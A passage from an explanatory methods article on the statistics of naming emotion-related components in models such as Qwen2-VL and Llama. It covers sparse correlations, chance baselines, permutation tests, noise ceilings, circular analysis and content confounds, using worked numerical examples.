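Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and label. The study reduced this to $0.72 by showing workers the most informative images more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Emotion studies that use Cowen and Keltner's clips do not need this correction, because people have already rated every clip and the same ratings can be used for any component.

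### Where Pearson's r is weak on emotion data

When a sparse component is compared with a rare category, a few clips determine most of r, because both lists are mostly zeros. Suppose a component and a category both have the value 1 on the same five clips out of 100 and 0 on the rest. Each of the five adds 0.95² = 0.90 to the numerator of r, and each of the others adds 0.05² = 0.0025, so the five clips contribute 95% of the total. Similarly, a correlation over 2,180 clips depends mainly on about 22 of them if the emotion occurs in only 1%.

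Errors in the ratings also matter more when a category is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their online workers made errors about 13% of the time when marking concepts in images. At that rate, a single rater would correctly mark about 19 of the 22 clips and wrongly mark about 280 of the others. Averaging over 9 to 17 raters shrinks the false marks but does not remove them.

One extreme clip can also create a correlation by itself. Here are ten invented clips:

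| Clips | Component | Fear (share of raters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 |

Over the first nine clips, r is exactly 0, because every component value occurs with every fear score. Adding the tenth raises r to 2.25 / √(28.5 × 0.285) = 0.79, about the same as the correlation behind Qwen2-VL's "craving" label. Spearman's correlation rises only to 0.29.

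A single clip affects r far less when there are 2,180 clips, but a handful can still produce a substantial correlation. If ten clips lie ten standard deviations above the mean on both lists, and the two lists are otherwise unrelated, r is about 0.46. Values this far from the mean are normal for components that are rarely active. For example, a component that is 1 on 1% of clips and 0 elsewhere is about ten standard deviations above its mean whenever it is active. Qwen2-VL's component 20 has only one label, "horror", with r = 0.299. This correlation could come from a moderate relation across many clips or a strong one in a few.

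Discarding extreme clips automatically would be a mistake. If a component responds to a rare emotion, it should be high on those clips, so removing them would remove the evidence. Pearson's r gives these clips more weight than Spearman's correlation does, which is why it works for rare concepts and Spearman's fails. A better check is to plot the component against the ratings and recompute r with each of the top clips left out in turn. If leaving out one clip takes r from 0.79 to 0, the label depends on that clip alone.

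Finally, r measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose five clips have valence ratings of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a component has the values 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The component measures how far a clip is from neutral, so valence predicts it perfectly, but r is 0 and the labelling rule would not name the component after valence. Spearman's correlation is also 0, so it would not help.

A milder version of this problem affects every comparison between SPoSE components and affective dimensions, because the components cannot go below zero while the dimensions run in two directions from a neutral midpoint. Suppose a component rises linearly with pleasantness above the midpoint and is zero for neutral and unpleasant clips. If the clips are spread evenly over the nine points of the scale, the component's correlation with valence is only 0.89, even though it tracks the pleasant half perfectly.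 Category ratings have the same shape as the components, so this limit does not apply to them.

This may be part of why Du and colleagues found that the models' components follow categories more than dimensions. In the human system built from category ratings, 28 of the 30 components correlate with a category above 0.95. In the one built from dimension ratings, no component correlates with any rating above 0.867, and most stay below 0.5. Shape is probably not the only cause, because fitting 30 components to 14 scales also tends to spread each scale over several components.

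## How strong a correlation must be to count as evidence

The labelling rule names every component, however weak its best match, so a reader has to judge from the correlation whether to trust the name. A correlation can be strong in one sense and weak in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- Chance: is the correlation larger than unrelated lists would produce by luck?
- Size: how much of the component's behaviour does the label describe?
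- Ceiling: how close is the correlation to the highest value that noisy ratings allow?
- Margin: does the top term fit clearly better than the runner-up?

A correlation can be weak even when chance is unlikely to explain it. For example, Qwen2-VL's component 25 correlates with romance at 0.199. Chance would almost never produce a correlation this large over 2,180 independent clips, but the match is weak, and ratings of control fit the component almost as well.

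### What luck alone produces

Two unrelated lists rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. If the stimuli are independent, the correlations between unrelated lists form a bell curve around zero. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is 1/√(n − 1) for n stimuli. With 2,180 clips, the standard error is 1/√2,179 = 0.021, and 95% of the correlations lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or between −0.042 and 0.042.

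These limits suit a single correlation chosen in advance, but the labelling rule picks the best of 48. If all 48 terms are unrelated to the component and to each other, the chance that every correlation stays within the limits is 0.95⁴⁸ = 0.085, so at least one falls outside them 91% of the time.

The best match of an unrelated component is typically a correlation of about r = 0.052, in either direction. All 48 correlations stay within this limit half of the time, which requires each one to do so with probability 0.5^(1/48) = 0.9857. On a bell curve, that probability corresponds to 2.45 standard errors, or r = 0.052. Qwen2-VL's component 8 matches contempt best, at 0.053, which is almost exactly what 48 lists of random numbers would give.

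Labelling all 30 components involves 1,440 correlations, so it requires a stricter limit. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive at 5%, each correlation needs a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a value at least as extreme) below 0.05 / 1,440 = 0.000035, which corresponds to 4.14 standard errors, or r = 0.089. The threshold of 0.1 that Du and colleagues use for "interpretable" components is slightly higher, so it would guard reasonably well against chance if the clips were independent and the bell curve fitted.

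### Related clips, correlated terms and rare emotions

The clips are probably not independent, because they come from web searches for particular emotions, which tend to return many similar clips. Du and colleagues removed 16 duplicates, but ten different clips of kittens can still have nearly the same ratings and component values, in which case they provide little more evidence than one clip.

If the clips fall into groups of m similar ones, the effective number of clips is roughly

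n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵧ]

where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the shares of variance in the component and the ratings that come from differences between groups. In the table, the first row assumes independent clips. The second assumes groups of ten with half of the variance in each list between groups, and the third assumes groups of ten identical clips.

| Effective number of clips | Standard error | Limit for one correlation | Typical best of 48 | Limit for 1,440 correlations |
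|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,180 | 0.021 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 671 | 0.039 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 218 | 0.068 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The third row is an extreme case, but under it about 12 of Qwen2-VL's 30 components would fail. Even under the second row, a best-match correlation of 0.1 would be close to what chance typically produces.

Correlations between terms have the opposite effect, but a small one. They lower the best match expected by chance, because 48 overlapping terms provide fewer than 48 independent chances of a high correlation. Approach and safety, for example, correlate at 0.867 and 0.855 with the same component of the human system built from dimension ratings, so they must correlate with each other at 0.48 or more. If the 48 terms amounted to only 20 independent ones, the typical best match by chance would fall from 0.052 to 0.045.

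Rare emotions cause a more serious problem, because the bell curve is a bad approximation when both lists are mostly zeros. Suppose a component and a category are each 1 on 22 of the 2,180 clips and 0 on the rest. If both are 1 on just three of the same clips, r is 0.128. Under the bell curve, the chance of a correlation this high is less than one in a hundred million. Counting the ways two random sets of 22 clips can overlap gives a chance of about one in 800. With 30 components and 34 categories, all equally rare, at least one such match would be likely by chance.

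### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids the bell curve by using the data to find out what luck would produce. For one component, it works as follows:

1. Compute the correlations with all 48 rating vectors and note the largest absolute value.
2. Shuffle the ratings among the clips, so that each clip receives all 48 ratings of some randomly chosen clip.
3. Recompute the 48 correlations and note the largest absolute value again.
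4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (T + 1), where T is the number of shuffles and k is the number in which the largest value was at least as high as the real one.

Keeping each clip's 48 ratings together when shuffling preserves the correlations between terms. The component keeps its many zeros and few high values, so the test allows for sparsity. To cover all 30 components at once, researchers can record the largest of the 1,440 correlations in each shuffle and compare every real correlation with those maxima.

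*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied this approach to TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables. The researchers gave it hospital emergency records and looked for neurons that tracked particular diagnoses. They used mutual information instead of r because it also detects nonlinear relations. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had a link to a diagnosis that was both significant and significantly selective, meaning that the link made up an unusually large share of the neuron's links to all diagnoses.

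Knauer and colleagues first removed diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. A similar cut-off would remove most of the emotion categories, because few are the top-rated emotion in 100 or more clips.

Some tests use a formula instead of shuffling. The test in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) assumes that a neuron's scores for different concepts are independent. This would be a poor assumption for emotion ratings, because a component that correlates with safety will usually correlate with valence too.

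Permutation tests also work for more complicated measures of agreement. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured how easily a classifier could use the activity of a whole language model layer to tell two emotions apart. For each layer, they drew a flat map with hard-to-separate emotions close together, then rotated and scaled it to fit human valence and arousal ratings of 17 emotion words. Even a random map would fit somewhat, because the rotation is chosen to give the best fit. They therefore shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times per layer and refitted the map after every shuffle, so the shuffled maps had the same advantage.

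The real map fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 layers of Llama-3-70B. The paper mentions no correction for testing many layers, but at the 5% level chance alone would produce only about two, two and four such layers respectively. Each layer builds on the output of the one before it, so the 36 layers in Gemma-2-9B are not 36 independent confirmations.

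Shuffling ratings among individual clips lets too many components pass the test when some clips are similar. If ten kitten clips end up with ten unrelated sets of ratings, the shuffled data no longer have the groups that made large chance correlations possible in the real data. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping similar clips and shuffling whole groups.

### How large a correlation has to be to describe a component

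A large test set makes very weak correlations statistically significant. A single correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level with 17 words, but only 0.042 with 2,180 independent clips, which explains less than 0.2% of the variance.

For sparse components, the number of active clips that fit the label shows the strength of a correlation more clearly than the variance explained does. Suppose again that a component is active on 22 clips and that the category in its label also applies to 22. The label then fits about two of the component's active clips at r = 0.1, seven at 0.3, 11 at 0.5, and 18 at 0.8. In this simple case, a label with a correlation below 0.5 is wrong for most of the component's active clips.

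The next table shows how many of the 30 components in each system have a top correlation above each of three thresholds, based on the list of labels that Du and colleagues published.

| System | Above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 12 | 5 |
| Human, from category ratings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Human, from dimension ratings | 30 | 22 | 7 |

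Du and colleagues describe the vast majority of the components as highly interpretable, but this depends on their correlation threshold of 0.1. The median top correlation is 0.31 for Qwen2-VL and 0.27 for Llama. Eight of Llama's 27 "interpretable" components have a top correlation between 0.10 and 0.14, so the best term for each explains less than 2% of its variance.

The components in the bottom row come entirely from people's emotion ratings, yet only seven of them have correlations above 0.5, which is a reason not to treat 0.5 as a strict requirement. A component can carry emotional information without matching any single term well. A low correlation is therefore stronger evidence against the label than against a link to emotion.

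Zero correlation is also an unrealistic baseline. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that almost all psychological variables correlate slightly with one another, and called this the "crud factor". Clips of puppies likewise differ from clips of car crashes in colour, speed, setting and number of people, as well as in their ratings for nearly every emotion. A component that tracks any of these things will correlate with some emotion term, and a test on 2,180 clips will often detect the correlation. A better-than-chance correlation is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. It is fairer to compare it with the correlations that simpler systems reach, such as untrained networks.

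Some psychologists think researchers dismiss weak correlations too easily. Funder and Ozer (2019) argue that squaring r is misleading because it makes effects with real consequences look negligible. They call 0.1 a small effect, 0.2 a medium one and 0.3 a large one, and they consider 0.4 or more in psychological research likely to be a gross overestimate. By this standard, component 25's label would have a medium correlation. Jacob Cohen's widely taught convention instead calls 0.3 medium. *Benchmarks* points out that Cohen considered such cut-offs arbitrary and a last resort.

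Part of the case for small effects is that they can accumulate. Suppose a component correlates with fear at only 0.1, and someone averages its values over N texts that are all equally frightening. If everything else that affects the component is random noise, the correlation between these averages and fear is

√[ N r² / (1 + (N − 1) r²) ]

For N = 100 this is √(1 / 1.99) = 0.71. A system that monitors thousands of a model's outputs could therefore use a component that provides almost no information about a single text.

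The calculation works only if the other influences cancel out. *Not all effects are indispensable* objects to accumulation arguments in psychology because more than one mechanism usually affects the size of an effect outside the study. For instance, if a component also responds to violence, averaging over a hundred violent texts will strengthen that signal too, whether or not the texts are frightening. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* requires evidence or a falsifiable argument for any claim that a small effect matters. For a component, that evidence could be a test showing that its averages track fear across many kinds of text.

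Accumulation also does not help someone who wants to know what a component responds to. They would expect the label "fear" to describe the individual clips on which the component has a high value, but at r = 0.1 it does not describe most of them.

### How noise in the ratings limits the correlation

Even a component that tracked fear perfectly would not correlate with fear ratings at 1, because the ratings contain noise. A different group of raters would have given somewhat different scores. Noise increases the variance of the ratings, which is in the denominator of r, but adds nothing on average to the numerator. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula gives the result:

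r observed = r true × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

Since the true correlation between the component vector and the rating vector cannot exceed 1, the highest observable correlation, or noise ceiling, is √(Rₓ × Rᵧ). Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the component vector and the rating vector, respectively. A vector's reliability is the share of its variance that would recur if someone repeated the measurement.

Averaging over more raters makes the ratings more reliable. If R₁ is the correlation between the answers of two individual raters across the clips, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of N raters:

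R_N = N × R₁ / [1 + (N − 1) × R₁]

If two raters' fear ratings correlate at 0.2, the average of 12 raters has a reliability of (12 × 0.2) / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75. The highest correlation that a perfectly reliable component could have with that average is √0.75 = 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then give an estimated true correlation of 0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69. If the component's own reliability is 0.9, the ceiling drops to √(0.75 × 0.9) = 0.82 and the estimate rises to 0.73.

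The agreement between individual raters makes a large difference. The table assumes 12 raters and a perfectly reliable component.

| Correlation between two raters | Reliability of the average | Ceiling | True correlation if 0.50 is observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The same observed correlation can therefore be mediocre for an emotion people agree on and excellent for one they disagree on. The number of raters per clip matters less. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.2, the ceiling on the correlation rises only from 0.83 with nine raters, the fewest for any clip, to 0.90 with 17, the most.

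To estimate reliability without comparing every pair of raters, researchers can divide the raters into two random halves, average the ratings in each half and correlate the two averages. In the example above, each half would have six raters and the averages would correlate at 0.60. The Spearman–Brown formula with N = 2 then gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75 for the average of all 12 raters.

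Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used this method on ratings of images. The reliability was 0.963 for arousal and 0.992 for valence in one set of 900 images, and 0.862 for beauty in another set of 562. They took the reliability itself as the ceiling, although Spearman's formula gives its square root when the predictor has no noise. Image-recognition networks predicted the beauty ratings with a mean correlation of 0.671. Using the reliability as the ceiling suggests that the networks explained 61% of the explainable variance (0.671² / 0.862²), while using its square root gives 52% (0.671² / 0.862).

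In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues applied a rearranged Spearman–Brown formula to people's facial reactions to Cowen and Keltner's clips. One American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variance in the average American reaction, so the highest correlation obtainable from a single reaction was √0.145 = 0.38. By the same formula, the average of 12 reactions would have a reliability of 0.67, and the highest correlation obtainable from it would be 0.82.

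In one place, Cowen and colleagues describe the starting value for their formula as the square of the correlation between raters. This seems to be a slip, because elsewhere they take the square root of that correlation as the ceiling for one response. Anyone who copies the formula and squares a correlation of 0.2 first would get a reliability of 0.33 for 12 raters instead of 0.75.

Reliability also depends on who the raters are. Cowen and colleagues compared English-language and Japanese reports on the same clips and corrected for disagreement within each group. The two groups' reports correlated at 0.92 for amusement, 0.74 for valence and −0.07 for arousal. A component that closely matches American arousal ratings might not match Japanese ones at all, even if both sets of ratings were perfectly reliable.

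Du and colleagues corrected for reliability when they compared models' choices with the simulated human choices, but not when they assigned labels. Some of the weaker labels may therefore be better than they look. In the clearest case, component 9 correlates with craving at 0.794, so the reliability of the craving ratings is probably at least 0.794² = 0.63.

The correction assumes that the noise in the two lists is independent. This is false for the human system built from category ratings, because its components and labels come from the same ratings. Any rater error appears in both lists, so the system's near-perfect correlations do not mean that another group of raters would agree that closely.

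Correcting a correlation for noise also does not make it less likely to be due to chance. With a noise ceiling of 0.87, component 8's correlation rises from 0.053 to 0.061, but its standard error rises in the same proportion. Researchers should therefore test the uncorrected correlation against chance and use the corrected one only to judge how strong the relationship is.

### Whether the top term beats the runner-up

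A component's strong correlation with fear ratings is weak evidence for the label "fear" if the component correlates just as strongly with horror ratings. Checking this requires a test of the difference between two correlations that share the same component and clips. If the second correlation is negative, reversing the sign of its ratings makes the two comparable.

Treating the two correlations as independent would usually overstate the uncertainty. Fear and horror ratings overlap, so an unusual set of clips tends to push both correlations in the same direction, and the gap changes less than either one. For weak correlations, the standard error of the gap is about

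√[ 2 × (1 − r₁₂) / n ]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two rating vectors. If r₁₂ is 0.2, the standard error over 2,180 independent clips is 0.027. If r₁₂ is 0.9, it is only 0.010. For stronger correlations, statisticians use fuller versions of this formula, such as Steiger's test.

For component 25, the gap of 0.003 between romance and control is far too small to show which label fits better. For component 1, aesthetic appreciation correlates at 0.672 and calmness at 0.594, a gap of 0.078. If the two ratings correlate with each other at 0.5, the fuller formula gives a standard error of 0.015, so the gap is about five standard errors. Aesthetic appreciation therefore fits better on clips like these, even though the labelling rule keeps both terms.

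The rule's gap of 0.1 is therefore cautious if the clips are independent. But if the effective sample size is only 218 clips, the standard error of the gap between two weak correlations rises to 0.086 when r₁₂ is 0.2, and a gap of 0.1 could easily arise by chance.

In the published list, the top term's correlation is at least 0.1 higher than the next term's for only seven of Qwen2-VL's components and six of Llama's. If the top correlation must also exceed 0.5, six remain for Qwen2-VL (romance, triumph, craving, sexual desire, nostalgia and adoration) and two for Llama (adoration and sadness).

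Researchers can avoid the formulas by bootstrapping. They draw 2,180 clips at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recompute all 48 correlations and note which term ranks first. After thousands of draws, they can report how often each term did so. If romance ranked first in 40% of the draws and control in 35%, the label "romance" would not be a clear result. As with permutation tests, it is safer to draw whole groups of similar clips than individual ones.

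### Confirming a label on new clips

Choosing the highest of 48 correlations also exaggerates its size. Each observed correlation includes random error, and the highest is more likely than the others to have been raised by it. If a component's true correlation with each of ten terms is 0.10 and the errors are independent, the highest of the ten observed correlations averages about 0.10 + 1.54 × 0.021 = 0.13. With only 218 effective clips, it averages about 0.20, twice the true value. The exaggeration is negligible when one term is far ahead of the rest, as craving is, because random error would not change which term ranks first.

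The simplest remedy is to choose the label using half of the clips and measure its correlation on the other half. The second correlation has no upward bias, because it was not used to choose the label. Researchers would not have to refit the components of the two models, since those were fitted without the ratings. But similar clips should go into the same half, or chance correlations in the first half will partly recur in the second.

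Splitting the clips in half barely changes how strong a correlation must be. The standard error rises to 0.030 with 1,090 clips, but each component now needs one test instead of 48, and the first half has already determined the expected sign. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 such tests, a correlation must exceed about 0.09, the same threshold as for 1,440 correlations over all the clips.

Many labels can fail when researchers check them on new material. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) reports a test of the labels for 64 neurons in an image classifier, using images from Google. The researchers counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images showing the named concept activated the neuron. Only 32 labels passed. For 29 of those, the neuron also responded significantly more strongly to the named concept than to other images.

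That criterion measures precision, so a label that is too specific can pass. One neuron received the label "snowy mountain" and was active on 95% of the new images of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of the other images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a check with the same weakness, in which researchers generate images from the label and count how many activate the neuron. A correlation over held-out clips would reveal the problem.

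New clips are a harder test than a held-out half of the old ones, because both halves came from the same searches. But new clips need new human ratings, so few studies will be able to check every label this way.

### What to report with a label

A reader can only judge a label if the study gives the following information about it:

- the term, the sign of the correlation and its value on clips that played no part in choosing the term
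- the number of clips, and how the researchers dealt with groups of similar ones
- the number of terms they tried, and a p-value for the best match that takes all of them into account
- the reliability of the ratings for that term, and the ceiling it implies
- the runner-up, its correlation and how often the top term won when the researchers resampled the clips

The entry for an invented component might read: "The label is fear, with r = 0.49 on 1,090 held-out clips and 0.52 on the clips used to choose the label. Fear was the best of 48 terms, with p = 0.0001 from 10,000 shuffles of whole groups of clips. The ceiling is 0.87, which gives a corrected r of 0.56. Horror came second at 0.45, and fear came first in 95% of resamples."

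## What else can produce the correlation

A correlation too strong to be chance can still come from something other than a representation of the emotion. Researchers may have used the ratings to build the component, or the component may track what the clips show rather than how people feel about it. Permutation tests do not detect either problem. Shuffling craving ratings, for example, breaks their link to the food in the clips as well as to the craving people feel, so a component that detects only food would easily pass the test.

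### Components built from the ratings

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned brain researchers against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. This distorts the statistics and invalidates the significance tests unless the result is independent of the selection. They define a circular analysis as "one whose assumptions distort its results" (quoted in The Psychologist).

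A simulation from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. The simulated brain region responded equally to two conditions, A and B. The researchers selected points for the region by how much more they responded to A than to a third condition, D. Points where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected. Comparing A with B in the same data then gave a difference at p < 0.01, although the true difference was zero. The difference disappeared when the researchers used independent data to define the region.

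Choosing the best of 48 emotion terms is a mild form of double dipping, and testing the chosen term on held-out clips corrects for it. The problem is much worse when the components are derived from the ratings, as in one of the human systems studied by Du and colleagues. The same 34 category scores determined both the simulated choices used to learn the components and the labels, and 28 of the 30 components correlate with a category above 0.95.

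The 28 correlations are not a finding about human emotion, and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that people organise emotions into categories. If the raters had ticked emotions at random, their scores would still have determined the simulated choices, and the fit would probably have recovered many of those scores. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes this kind of mistake as presenting existing knowledge as new discovery, and estimates that it affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. Du and colleagues treat the human systems as benchmarks, which is reasonable.

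The correlations are still useful for checking the pipeline, because the right answer is known in advance. If the procedure could not recover categories from choices that depend only on category, its failure to find them in Qwen2-VL would be weak evidence that the model lacks them.

The check also shows that the procedure misses some categories. Only 29 of the 34 appear as labels, since two components are both labelled "sexual desire" (at 0.973 and 0.634). No component is labelled contempt, disappointment, envy, guilt or pride, probably because few clips evoke them strongly. The procedure did not produce a "guilt" component even from data that included guilt scores, so the lack of one in Qwen2-VL is weak evidence that the model does not represent guilt.

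Some results from the human system built from the 14 dimension ratings are not circular. Its component 6 correlates with anxiety at 0.666 and with fear at 0.634. Neither term is among the 14 dimensions, and a separate group of people supplied the category ratings, so the procedure did not guarantee a match.

### Labels that enter halfway

The sparse-autoencoder study by Wu and colleagues is partly circular. They started with 9,215 English words associated with 26 emotions, each word described by thousands of features. They trained a second network, guided by the words' emotion labels, to compress these features into three axes. They then correlated the axes with valence and arousal ratings for the 7,178 words that had them. All three axes correlated significantly with both ratings.

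Training did not use the ratings, so the correlations were not guaranteed. But the emotion labels already contain much of the same information, because words associated with joy are mostly pleasant and words associated with fear are mostly unpleasant. Suppose two joy words have valence ratings of 6 and 8, and two fear words have ratings of 2 and 4. An axis that encodes only the label, with +1 for joy words and −1 for fear words, still correlates with valence at 8 / √(4 × 20) = 0.89.

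*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes reducing a dataset using a criterion related to the outcome as a form of circular analysis. In the journal version of their study, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe the emotion space as "remarkably structured by" valence and arousal. To find out how much of that structure comes from the labels, they could give each word another word's features, keep its correct label, and repeat the training. They could also leave some words out of the training and compute the correlations only on those.

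A separate analysis in the same study avoids the problem. Wu and colleagues trained models to predict the valence and arousal of 13,915 English words from the features, and tested them on words left out of training. Features from the emotion spaces that English and Chinese shared predicted the ratings better than features outside both spaces. This is sounder evidence that the features carry information about valence and arousal, but it does not show that a language model is needed to obtain that information.

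### Components that track content

The human ratings were not used to fit the components of Qwen2-VL and Llama, so labelling those components by their correlation with the ratings is not circular. A confound, which is a third factor related to both the component and the ratings, could still explain the labels. The cute-animal components of both models received the label "adoration", but a component that detects only puppies and kittens could get that label too, just as one that detects only food could get the label "craving".

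If content is the only link between a component and a rating, their correlation is the product of two others:

r(component, rating) = r(component, content) × r(content, rating)

For example, if a component correlates with the presence of cute animals at 0.9, and the presence of cute animals correlates with adoration at 0.7, the component will correlate with adoration at 0.63. Qwen2-VL's adoration component has almost exactly this correlation, 0.632, although the 0.9 and 0.7 are invented.

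Conwell and colleagues measured how well vision networks with no training in emotion predict people's feelings about images. They ran images through 180 networks, including 72 trained to recognise objects. For each layer of each network, they fitted a regression that predicted people's average ratings from the network's internal values, and tested it on images left out of the fit. On a set of 900 images, the object-recognition networks reached mean correlations of 0.69 for arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. The average network's predictions were closer to the group's average than 78% of individual raters were for arousal, but only 17% for valence.

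Most of this predictive power seems to come from recognising what is in the image rather than from simple properties such as edges. The correlation rose by 0.42 on average between a network's first layer and its last. The researchers compared 24 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, and the two trained to recognise objects and scenes did best. Category names were not necessary, since networks trained without labels predicted the ratings as well as those trained with them (0.688 and 0.685).

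The regressions also depended on the kind of image they were fitted to. One fitted to the beauty of landscapes in one image set predicted the beauty of landscapes in another at about 0.46. One fitted to faces averaged only 0.055 across the categories of the other set, apparently because it had learned what makes a face attractive, which doesn't help much in predicting the beauty of other images.

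Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception contributes more to human feelings than many psychological theories suggest. Their results mean that a network can correlate well with affect ratings without having learned anything about affect as such. These results are not exactly comparable to a labelled component, though, because a regression combines many features, with weights chosen to fit the ratings, whereas a component has to match the ratings on its own.

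### Partial correlation and variance partitioning

If researchers know what each clip shows, they can ask whether a component still matches the emotion once content is taken into account. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting from both lists whatever a straight-line prediction from the content explains. With x for the component, y for the rating and c for the content, it is

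r(x, y given c) = [ r(x,y) − r(x,c) × r(y,c) ] / √[ (1 − r(x,c)²) × (1 − r(y,c)²) ]

Here are eight invented clips and two components. Apart from some noise, the "animal tracker" depends only on whether the clip shows a cute animal, and the "adoration tracker" depends only on how much people adored the clip.

| Clip | Cute animal | Adoration | Animal tracker | Adoration tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
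| A | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| G | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |

Both components correlate with adoration at exactly 0.5, so the labelling rule could not tell them apart. Adoration and the presence of an animal correlate at 0.71. The animal tracker correlates with the presence of an animal at 0.71 and the adoration tracker at 0.35. The partial correlations with adoration are therefore

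- animal tracker: (0.5 − 0.71 × 0.71) / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0
- adoration tracker: (0.5 − 0.35 × 0.71) / √(0.875 × 0.5) = 0.38

The first is zero because the animal tracker's average doesn't vary with the adoration score within either group of clips in the table. It is 1 for clips without animals, whether the score is 0 or 0.4, and 3 for clips with animals, whether the score is 0.4 or 0.8.

In variance partitioning, researchers use the same information to predict a component from the content alone, from the rating alone and from both together, then compare how much of its variance each prediction explains.

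| Share of variance explained | Animal tracker | Adoration tracker |
|---|---|---|
| By content alone | 50% | 12.5% |
| By adoration alone | 25% | 25% |
| By both together | 50% | 25% |
| Only content can explain it | 25% | 0% |
| Only adoration can explain it | 0% | 12.5% |
| Either can explain it | 25% | 12.5% |

The last three rows can be calculated from the first three. For instance, the share that only adoration can explain is the share explained by both together minus the share explained by content alone.

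Half of the adoration tracker's match with adoration falls in the last row, even though the component was designed to ignore animals. People in this example adore clips with animals more, so statistics cannot show whether the overlap should be attributed to adoration or to animals. A low partial correlation therefore does not prove that a label is wrong. It is more informative to report that adoration explains 25% of this component's variance if the overlap is attributed to it, and 12.5% if it is not.

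Controlling for content with an imprecise measure leaves some of the confound in place. Suppose the researchers' measure of cute animals correlates at only 0.8 with the clips' actual cute-animal content. The pure animal detector from before, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, would then have a partial correlation with adoration of 0.39 instead of zero. A yes-or-no list of objects can easily be this imprecise, because it shows whether a clip contains a dog but not how cute the dog is.

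Second, using many content features can remove too much of a component's variance. Over n clips, k unrelated features explain about k / (n − 1) of it by chance. With 70 features and 2,180 clips, this is only 3%. But CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, represents an image as 768 numbers, which would explain 35% of the variance of pure noise over the same clips. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the content prediction on some clips and subtracting it on others.

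### Word vectors as a baseline

Unlike controlling for content, using a baseline does not require a list of what the clips show. Researchers put a much simpler system through the same procedure, and a label counts as evidence about the model only to the extent that the model does better than the simpler system.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did this with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of 300 numbers, which summarises the words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz represented a text by averaging its words' vectors, which discards word order. A word with two meanings has the same vector for both.

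One of the tests used stories like those that Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude with. In these stories, a character feels an emotion that the text never names. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from an independent replication, in which another model wrote about 12 emotions under the same instructions.

For each emotion, Barenholtz built a "story direction" by subtracting the average vector of all other stories from the average vector of that emotion's stories, then removing patterns that also occur in neutral dialogues. Barenholtz also built a "word direction" without using stories, by comparing the vector of the emotion's name with those of the other 11 names. The table shows how well both directions worked on 188 stories about topics not used in the fitting, with three published sets of word vectors. AUC is the probability that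 a story about the emotion scores higher than a story about another one, and accuracy is the share of stories assigned to the right emotion out of 12.

| Word vectors | Story direction, AUC | Story direction, accuracy | Word direction, AUC | Word direction, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% | 0.75 | 28% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48% | 0.78 | 33% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% | 0.80 | 31% |

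Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 8%. Banning the emotion word does little to hide the emotion, because the vocabulary that goes with it stays in the story. In Barenholtz's example, a story about desperation, a man has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest. Among Reddit comments written by people and labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym also had little effect, lowering the mean AUC by about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

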